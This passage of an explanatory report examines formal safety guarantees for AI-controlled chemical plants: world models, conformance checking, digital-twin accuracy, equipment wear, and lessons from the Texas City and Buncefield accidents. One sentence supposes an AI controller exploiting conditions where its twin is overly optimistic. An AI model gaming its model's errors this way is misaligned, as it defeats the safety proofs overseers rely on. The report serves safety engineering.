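| Geometric | Shapes, positions and movements | Will the robot arm hit the press? |
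| Discrete-event | Machines, queues and processing times | How many parts an hour can the line make? |
| First-principles | Physical and chemical equations | How hot does the tank get if the coolant stops? |
| Learned | A function fitted to plant data | What will the temperature be in five minutes if production continues as usual? |
| Mixed | Physical equations with some learned terms | How hot does the tank get, given how well its own jacket cools? |

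For the stirred tank, only a first-principles or mixed model is likely to be much use. A discrete-event model treats a batch as a block of time, so it could show that two batches will need the chiller at once, but not how hot either will get. The National Academies consider mixed models promising but find important gaps in the theory. They also report that methods for judging accuracy are less mature for models fitted to data than for some kinds of physical equations.

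### Why a good simulator isn't enough

Suppose the plant has a detailed simulator of the tank, but the verifier can only run it, not see its equations. If the coolant arrives at between 8 and 19 °C, testing each whole degree takes 12 runs, and none of them rules out a runaway at 14.5 °C. Ten such variables would have about 62 billion combinations, which would take nearly 2,000 years to test at one second each and would still leave gaps between the tested values.

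Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide, and put a trained black-box simulator at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. Level 4 requires a formally verified "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics, meaning a simpler model that over-approximates them.

The tank's trip value was calculated from a simple model of this sort, in which the tank heats by at most 2 °C a minute below 150 °C. If the simulated tank also stays within this limit, any proof that relies only on the limit covers the simulator too. Engineers who can read the simulator's equations may be able to derive the limit from them. Otherwise they have to estimate it from simulation runs, and the proof then rests on a statistical assumption.

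A model can also predict well and still mislead a controller. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what is likely from working out what would happen if someone changed the conditions. In the tank's records, the coolant valve is probably wide open mainly when the tank is hot, so a learned model might associate an open valve with high temperatures. This helps it predict the temperature, but a controller using the model to choose valve positions might close the valve to cool the tank.

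### Checking a model against plant data

A model conforms to a plant if it allows everything the plant does. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare three versions of conformance.

The weakest, reachset conformance, requires each measurement to lie within the range the model allows at that moment. This is enough to transfer a proof that the tank never exceeds 150 °C from the model to the real tank, but not a proof about how one moment relates to another. For example, a model might allow the tank to stay at any constant temperature from 119 to 121 °C, while the real tank drifts from 119 to 121 °C. Every measurement is in range, but a proof that the temperature never changes would hold for the model and not for the real tank.

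Trace conformance avoids this by requiring the model to reproduce each run as a whole. Engineers would need this kind of conformance for the rule that the feed valve closes within ten seconds of the tank passing 145 °C. The strictest version, simulation conformance, also requires the model to match the plant's internal states, so someone has to measure them. Measuring them would be difficult for the limit on S, which depends on the amount of unreacted feed.

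To build a conforming model, engineers can start with an ordinary one and add uncertain terms, such as an error in the heat transfer. An optimiser then finds the smallest ranges for these terms that make the model cover every recorded run. But the plant could still behave in a way that none of those runs captured. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges that engineers can check conformance only for the recorded samples and can't prove it in general.

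### What 1,000 good batches can show

Suppose engineers compare the twin with 1,000 past batches that they didn't use to build it, and the largest difference between the predicted and measured temperatures is 1.2 °C. If these batches and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, each of the 1,001 has the same chance of having the largest error. The twin's error on the next batch therefore exceeds 1.2 °C with probability at most 1 in 1,001.

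Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a version for models with several adjustable ranges. Under some technical conditions, the average probability that a new run stays within the model is at least:

1 − (number of adjustable ranges) / (number of runs + 1)

One range and 1,000 runs give the permitted failure rate of 1 in 1,001 mentioned above. Ten ranges would raise it to about 1%, so a more flexible model needs more data to keep the rate as low.

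These figures are averages over all the sets of batches that the plant might have recorded. An unusually smooth set would make the twin look more accurate than it is. If the batches are independent, the engineers can be 99% confident only that the chance of a larger error is below about 1 in 217. The comparison also uses measured temperatures, so if the thermometer can read 2 °C too low, the real tank could be 3.2 °C hotter than the twin predicts while the measured error stays within the 1.2 °C limit.

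Even 1 in 1,001 is a high rate for a safety argument. A plant that makes 300 batches a year could expect a larger error about once every three years, whereas the company tolerates a burst vessel only once in 20,000 years. Most of those errors would be harmless, but showing from batch records alone that they occur no more than once in 20,000 years would take about 6 million batches, or 20,000 years of production. Plant data can therefore support a proof about the control layer, but protection against a burst vessel has to come from well-understood physics and an independent shutdown system.

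### New conditions and accidents

Batches stop being exchangeable when the next one differs systematically from the earlier ones, for example because the plant has a new supplier or makes larger batches. A new controller also breaks exchangeability. If operators have always kept the tank near 120 °C, their records provide little evidence about what happens when an AI runs it at 128 °C. An AI trained on the twin might even favour conditions where the twin is too optimistic, since these would look the most profitable.

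Lützow, Urbano and colleagues doubled one setting of the pressure controller on a test bench for car brakes. For part of the next test, between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the brake's behaviour was outside the range that the old model allowed.

Accidents are even less like the recorded batches. If none of the 1,000 batches had a cooling failure, the 1.2 °C limit gives no information about the twin's error during one. Suppose the twin underestimates the heat of reaction by 10%. In normal batches the temperature loop compensates, so the error hardly shows. If the cooling then fails at 60 °C with 60% of the feed unreacted, the twin predicts a rise of 54 °C, to 114 °C, but the tank reaches 120 °C, where the mixture starts to decompose. Engineers would be more likely to find this error by measuring the heat of reaction in a laboratory than by collecting another thousand normal batches.

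### How accurate are real twins?

Published error figures for digital twins in working factories seem to be scarce. The National Academies heard repeatedly that publicity about digital twins outweighs the evidence for their success.

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes learned twins that have been in production since 2023. Liveline Technologies, which supplies AI control to car-industry factories, uses them to train its AI controllers. Across three factories, the twins predicted the direction of change correctly 78% of the time on average. The typical error was 0.05, apparently on a scale where each signal runs from 0 to 1.

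This error is a median, which suits noisy factory data but not a safety proof, because the largest errors could be many times bigger without changing the median. The figures also come from the company's own dashboards, without an outside audit. Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents caused by the AI, but a PID controller runs in parallel and takes over if the AI's set points are out of range. The safety record is therefore weak evidence that the twins are accurate.

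Test benches provide better measurements of simpler equipment. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested the same brake hot, cold, wet and corroded. A single conventional model fitted to six tests had a mean squared pressure error 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to one test each. When the researchers added uncertainty ranges, one model covered all six tests and two held-back tests. But with six ranges and six tests, their formula guarantees an average coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. They acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests.

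Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff had more data, from a KUKA industrial robot. They fitted a model to 200 short recordings, and its ranges covered about 98% of new recordings, slightly above the guaranteed average of 97%. But each recording lasted only about half a second, and errors can build up for much longer in a chemical batch.

### Can AI build the model?

*Sketch2Simulation* (2026) describes building detailed process models as a major bottleneck that takes a lot of expert time. Several groups now use language models for this work. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (Liang, 2026) connects a language model to a commercial simulator so that engineers can give instructions in ordinary language. In *Context is all you need* (2026), AI agents design a chemical process, write the simulation and revise it in response to results and error messages.

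Error messages reveal only some of the mistakes in a factory model. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent built factory models for 18 tasks. It produced a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts, taking about two minutes each. The faulty models all ran normally but gave wrong answers, and comparison with reference models was the only check that caught all of them.

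An AI agent also rebuilt an expert's published model of a robotic welding workshop, and comparing the two revealed a mistake in the expert's version. After the correction, the models agreed to within 1%. Building a second model independently is evidently a good way to find mistakes. But the 1% figure measures only how closely the models match each other, not how closely either matches the workshop.

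*FacProcessTwin* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build digital twins from an Australian food manufacturer's safety procedures. Across 16 production processes, the model identified the steps with an F1 score of 95.2%, and each twin took about 5 minutes to build instead of 32. The twins show live readings on a process diagram but contain no physical equations, so they couldn't serve as world models for checking a temperature limit. Like these twins, though, any world model that uses live data has to match each reading to the right piece of equipment.

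This matching was the most dangerous step. Twenty readings each had two candidates for the same production step. A version that never referred readings to an operator matched 15 of them wrongly, including some for the temperature at which the plant sterilises food. A check against recorded data might miss such an error if the two candidate thermometers read much the same in normal operation. The full version referred all 20 readings to an operator.

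### When an update breaks the proof

Gu and colleagues' system retrains each product's models 3.2 times a quarter. Equipment or process changes prompt about two-thirds of the retraining, and worsening performance prompts the rest. About a fifth of the retrained models fail the company's tests. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a study of 3D printing, also argues for validating every updated model before using it.

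An earlier safety proof still applies to an updated model if the model allows only behaviour that the proof covered, and passing an accuracy test doesn't guarantee that. In the tank example, the coolant is at 50 °C and the jacket removes 1 kW for each degree the tank is hotter than the coolant. Suppose engineers have proved that the tank, starting from 60 °C, stays below 63 °C as long as the jacket removes between 0.95 and 1.05 kW per degree.

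New data then lowers the twin's estimate to 0.97 kW. If the estimate is accurate to within 0.01 kW, the true value is between 0.96 and 0.98 kW and the proof still holds. If it is accurate only to within 0.03 kW, the true value could be as low as 0.94 kW, which the proof doesn't cover. At 0.94 kW this tank always runs away, so no new proof could succeed without a change such as colder coolant.

Collecting more data can also invalidate a proof. If the plant hasn't changed, the method that Lützow, Urbano and colleagues use can only widen the model's ranges, because the new model has to cover both the old runs and the new ones. After they changed the brake controller, a single new test raised the allowance for braking torque from 0.27 to 0.73, so any proof based on the smaller allowance would have needed redoing. Engineers who change the equipment before they have new measurements can widen the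 ranges by judgement, but they have no statistical guarantee until they test the changed equipment.

A company could reduce this work by keeping two models. The twin used to optimise production could change as often as needed, while the proof used a fixed model with wider ranges. After each update, software would check that the twin and its estimated errors were still within those ranges. The wider ranges would reduce production somewhat.

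Modelling the plant in parts can also help. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that if the model of each part conforms to that part, the connected models conform to the whole system. With five pieces of equipment in three versions each, engineers would need to analyse 15 versions instead of 243 combinations. If a plant replaced its chiller, they could measure the new chiller alone, substitute its model for the old one and repeat the proof for the whole plant. But the combined model usually allows a wider range of behaviour than a model fitted to the whole plant at once, which makes the proof harder.

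## What happens to a guarantee when equipment wears, drifts or fails?

A proof about a reactor applies only while the real reactor stays within the limits of the proof's world model. Equipment can leave those limits gradually, as it wears, or suddenly, when something breaks or somebody changes it. Wear is easy to miss because control loops compensate for it until they have no capacity left.

### A fouled cooling jacket

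Suppose the stirred tank's jacket has an area of 10 m² and a heat transfer coefficient of 500 W/m²K when clean. The coolant can be at most 40 °C colder than the tank's set point, so at the set point the jacket can remove 500 × 10 × 40 = 200,000 W, or 200 kW. The reaction releases 160 kW, and engineers prove that the controller can hold the temperature.

Deposits then build up in the jacket (fouling). If the heat-transfer coefficient falls to 350 W/m²K, the jacket can remove only 140 kW. The other 20 kW heats the tank, and the proof no longer applies.

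The safety margin shrinks well before that point. If the reaction heat doubles with every 10 °C, the figures are:

| Coefficient (W/m²K) | Most heat the jacket can remove at the set point | Coolant needed to hold the set point | Largest overshoot the jacket can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 kW | 32 °C colder than the tank | 4.9 °C |
| 450 | 180 kW | 36 °C colder | 2.6 °C |
| 400 | 160 kW | 40 °C colder | None |
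| 350 | 140 kW | 46 °C colder (unavailable) | None |

In the first three rows, the tank can stay at its set point because the control loop sends colder coolant as the jacket fouls, so an operator who watches only the tank's thermometer would not notice the fouling.

### Other ways a plant leaves its model

Sensors drift. The tank's trip value of 145 °C allows for a thermometer that reads up to 2 °C low. If the thermometer drifts to 4 °C low, the tank is already at 149 °C when the trip acts. It can heat up by another 3 °C during the response, reaching 152 °C, which is above the safe operating limit of 150 °C.

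*Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment* (2026) describes how a valve sticks when friction between its stem and the packing that seals it stops the valve from following small changes in the command. When the command has changed enough, the valve breaks free and jumps to a new position. Plants rarely measure the true position, so engineers usually have to infer the fault from the commands and the process measurements. A robust MPC can treat the difference between the commanded and true positions as a disturbance, but only up to the size assumed in its proof.

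Catalysts age, and the effect can be hard to see. If the tank's catalyst loses half its activity, unreacted feed builds up to about twice its earlier level, at which point the reaction again uses feed as fast as the valve supplies it. The reaction then releases as much heat as before, so the temperature looks normal. But if 30% of the feed was unreacted at 60 °C, about 60% is now, and the temperature the tank could reach without cooling has risen from 90 to 120 °C. A controller can detect this if it calculates the unreacted feed from a heat balance, but not if it relies on the original reaction rate.

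Corrosion can disable equipment, or weaken a vessel until the design limit in the specification is too high. People also change plants without recording the changes. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, describe an environmental team that checked valves for leaks and tightened the packing on any that leaked. Weeks later an operator complained of sluggish, oscillating control, and the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing again.

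### How common are poor loops and sticking valves?

Desborough and Miller, who worked for the automation company Honeywell, report on 26,000 PID loops assessed around 2000. They classed 16% as excellent, 16% as acceptable, 22% as fair and 10% as poor. In the remaining 36%, the loop was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the recorded time. Some of those loops were meant to be off, such as one used only at start-up. ISA, a professional society for automation, cites an earlier study by Ender that found 30% of loops in manual.

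The figures are old, and Honeywell had an interest in selling software that monitors loops. A sluggish loop can also be safe. The loops in manual are the bigger problem for a guarantee, because a proof about a controller gives no assurance while the controller is switched off. MPC had the same problem. Desborough and Miller reported that up to 30% of MPC controllers were inoperative, and that operators had restricted a similar number so tightly that the controllers had almost no effect.

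At the chemical company Eastman, engineers found that the most common control problem was oscillation from valves that stuck or had too much play, which *A practical approach for large scale controller performance* calls "alarmingly common". But a small test at Engen's refinery in Durban suggests that a faulty valve doesn't always limit its control loop's performance. All seven valves tested failed the usual standard, which allows 1% for sticking and play combined, but only three were limiting performance.

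Desborough and Miller estimate that dynamic models existed for far less than 1% of the processes under ordinary control, and that most of those models were poorly documented or out of date. Models used for model predictive control (MPC) were better documented, but they also went out of date. At BP's Grangemouth refinery, engineers upgraded an MPC in 1998 without retesting the plant. The feed and the desired products changed that year, and the reactor temperatures began to oscillate. The remedy was to update a small fraction of the models, retune the PID loops and change some temperature limits.

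### A valve that nobody has tested

The tank's shut-off valve can get stuck unnoticed between tests. The average probability that it is stuck is half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, yearly tests (every 8,760 hours) give an average of 0.0044. The company tolerates a burst vessel once in 20,000 years, and the shutdown faces 0.01 demands a year, so the test interval matters a great deal:

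| Time between tests | Average probability that the valve is stuck | Integrity level | Burst vessel from this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0044 | 2 | Once in 23,000 years |
| 3 years | 0.013 | 1 | Once in 7,600 years |
| 5 years | 0.022 | 1 | Once in 4,600 years |

These figures are for the valve alone. The longer intervals are realistic because Engen could service most of its control valves only during shutdowns, which it planned every two or three years.

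The calculation assumes a perfect test. If a yearly test misses a tenth of the faults, and those faults remain until the company replaces the valve after ten years, the average is 0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044 = 0.0083. That is still level 2, but it exceeds the tank's limit of 0.005.

Tests sometimes miss faults. At BP's Texas City refinery, technicians often tested one level alarm by pushing its float with a rod. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), this method hid a defect in the float that probably kept the alarm from working on the day of the refinery's worst accident.

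### Texas City, March 2005

On 23 March 2005 the refinery's operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped liquid in for over three hours with the outlet closed. The tower overflowed, and its relief valves sent the liquid to a drum too small to hold it. Liquid shot out of the drum's stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

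The false reading came from the tower's level transmitter, which covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. Between 10 am and 1 pm its reading fell from 97% to 79% while the tower kept filling. At 1:04 pm it read 78%, equivalent to 2.4 metres, but the true level was 48 metres.

The transmitter measured the upward push of the liquid on a submerged float. This push depends on the liquid's density, and the technicians had not calibrated the instrument for this liquid's density at operating temperature. Once the liquid covered the float, adding more did not change the reading, but heating the liquid made it less dense and lowered the reading. The calibration came from data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The refinery had converted the tower to its current use in 1985.

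Would a verified controller have done better with the same reading? It depends on the specification:

- **Hold the level at 50%, as the written start-up procedure required.** The reading stayed above 50% all morning, so the controller would have kept the outlet open and probably prevented the accident.
- **Hold the level near the top of the range, as the operators preferred.** The controller would have kept the outlet closed as the reading fell, and the tower would have overflowed.
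- **Stop the feed above 72%, where the first alarm sounded.** Even with the faulty transmitter, this trip would have stopped the feed, because the reading never fell below 78% before the overflow.

The tower had no such trip. Operators usually filled it well above 50% at start-up, because they feared that a falling level would cut the flow to the furnace. They would probably have bypassed a trip at 72%, or asked for one that was inactive during start-up.

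A formal specification might not have covered overfilling. An earlier safety review had dismissed overfilling as not credible, citing the transmitter and its alarm, yet the refinery left both off its list of critical instruments.

The backup alarm had also failed because worn parts had jammed it, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. Supervisors knew the transmitter needed repair but postponed the work until after the start-up. The day before the explosion, a supervisor stopped the checks of critical alarms for lack of time, then initialled the form as though technicians had finished them.

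### Buncefield, December 2005

Nine months later, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major-accident hazards in Britain, identifies two failed instruments. The tank's level gauge stuck at 3:05 am on 11 December, at a reading below all three of its alarm levels. An independent switch should have closed the inlet when the tank was too full, but it didn't work either. By 5:37 am petrol was spilling from the roof, and over 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded just after 6 am. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

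The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position. The installers thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch after a test meant to reveal hidden failures.

A verified controller would not have prevented the Buncefield overflow, because it would have received a constant, acceptable level reading and kept the inlet open. A proof that the inlet closes whenever the switch trips would have remained valid all night, because the switch never tripped. At Texas City, by contrast, the false reading was still high enough to justify action.

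The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and they didn't always log the fault. Another busy petrol tank at the site had operated for at least nine months without its independent switch.

Replacing old instruments reduces the risk of failure but doesn't eliminate it. Two days after Buncefield, a tower overfilled at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, and flames shot out of two furnaces. The level transmitter that failed there was newly installed, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

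### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to widen the ranges in the world model. For the tank, engineers could prove safety for any coefficient down to 350 W/m²K. They would then have to limit the reaction heat to about 124 kW to leave enough spare cooling to correct a 2.6 °C overshoot. This would cut the plant's production rate by 22%, even when the jacket was clean.

Keeping a narrower range and checking it while the plant runs is usually cheaper. Software can estimate the jacket's coefficient by dividing the heat the coolant removes by the jacket's area and the temperature difference. If the coolant removes 160 kW through a 10 m² jacket at a difference of 36 °C, the coefficient is 160,000 / (10 × 36) = 444 W/m²K. A proof that requires at least 450 no longer applies, and the controller should reduce the feed or hand over to a backup.

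Measurement error narrows this range. If the true coefficient can be 5% below the estimate, the software has to act when the estimate falls to 474 instead of 450. For a jacket that loses 5 W/m²K a week, this cuts the time between cleanings from ten weeks to about five.

Similar checks could have exposed both false readings in 2005. At Buncefield, petrol was flowing in at 550 m³ an hour, and the tank should have been full by 5:20 am, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). In the ten minutes after the gauge stuck, another 92 m³ entered the 6,000 m³ tank. An alarm that compared the inflow with the gauge could have sounded at about 3:15 am, more than two hours before the overflow.

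At Texas City, 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower at 10:10 am. The outflow meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, although probably nothing was. Even with this second false reading, the difference between the two flows would have raised the level by about 9 metres an hour, enough to cross the transmitter's whole span in ten minutes. But the control system displayed inflow and outflow on separate screens and didn't calculate the difference between them.

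Such checks need data that the plant may not have. Supervisors at Buncefield couldn't see the flow rate in the pipeline that was filling the tank, and nobody told them when it rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour shortly before the explosion. Later versions of the gauge's software could warn when a tank's level reading didn't match its filling, but the COMAH Competent Authority notes that the site hadn't upgraded.

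Fault detection also produces false alarms. A large plant has up to 5,000 control loops. If software checks 1,000 of them once a minute, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, operators will get more than 500 false alarms a year. A less sensitive check would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to find real faults.

Some assumptions, such as the strength of a corroded wall, are hard to check during operation, so engineers have to check them through scheduled inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. If the jacket's heat-transfer coefficient can't fall by more than 5 W/m²K a week, a certificate that requires at least 450 W/m²K could last ten weeks from a clean start. Repeating the proof may take a computer only minutes, but inspecting the reactor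 interrupts production, which tempts a company to postpone the inspection.

All these remedies need a safe fallback for when a check fails. The tank has a good one, because closing the feed and turning off the heating prevents any rise in S, the temperature the tank would reach if all the unreacted feed reacted without cooling. The proof doesn't use the jacket's heat-transfer coefficient, so it holds however much the jacket fouls. It still depends on the valve closing and on a sound estimate of the unreacted feed. Where engineers can choose, they should base the fallback on quantities that don't change as equipment wears, such as the heat of reaction.

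At Buncefield, the fallback was an emergency stop button on the supervisors' display. It was meant to close the valves on all the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. To stop the pipeline that was filling the tank, the supervisors would have had to telephone another terminal or use an alarm point on a neighbouring site. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* accordingly emphasises high-integrity systems that keep the fuel inside the tank.

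### Can anyone prove that a physical plant is safe?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. They cite NASA's Perseverance rover, whose engineers formally verified the logic of its landing computer but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. The critics also doubt that anyone can confirm, without continual physical inspection, that a particular machine matches the one in the proof. At best, they expect guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

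Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI accept that a proof is about a model, but reply that the model needs to be conservative rather than exact. A monitor can then compare the plant with the model and switch to a backup if they conflict. Short guarantees are then enough, because the proof only has to show that the backup can still take over after the next step or two. One critic objects that such monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

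The fouled jacket supports the defenders, because the proof needs only a lower limit on the heat-transfer coefficient, not a prediction of how deposits form. Ordinary instruments can check that limit. The objection to monitoring is also mistaken here, because the guarantee needs both a proof that the tank is safe when the coefficient is above 450 and a monitor to check that it stays above 450.

The two accidents support the critics, though for a more ordinary reason than the one they stress, which is the difficulty of modelling complicated things such as human bodies. The physics of a tank that fills faster than it empties is simple, and the missing knowledge was about the condition of the instruments.

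No controller can be proved safe if the model allows every instrument to fail in any way at any time, but a model that allows only one failure at a time excludes both accidents. Engineers could instead estimate how often several instruments fail together. The usual calculation assumes independent failures, though, and can be badly wrong. Suppose the transmitter, the backup alarm and the sight glass at Texas City each had a 1% chance of being out of order. If their failures were independent, all three would be out of order at once one time in a million. But the failures shared a cause, poor maintenance, and the refinery started the tower with all three instruments out of order.

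The critics are right that a guarantee about a plant depends on continual inspection, and "guaranteed" is a risky word if it leads managers to spend less on maintenance. The objection is weaker in the process industry than elsewhere, because plants with safety instrumented systems are already supposed to test them regularly. But a signature is poor evidence that a test took place. A certificate that depends on a yearly valve test should require a recording of the valve closing and expire if nobody supplies one.
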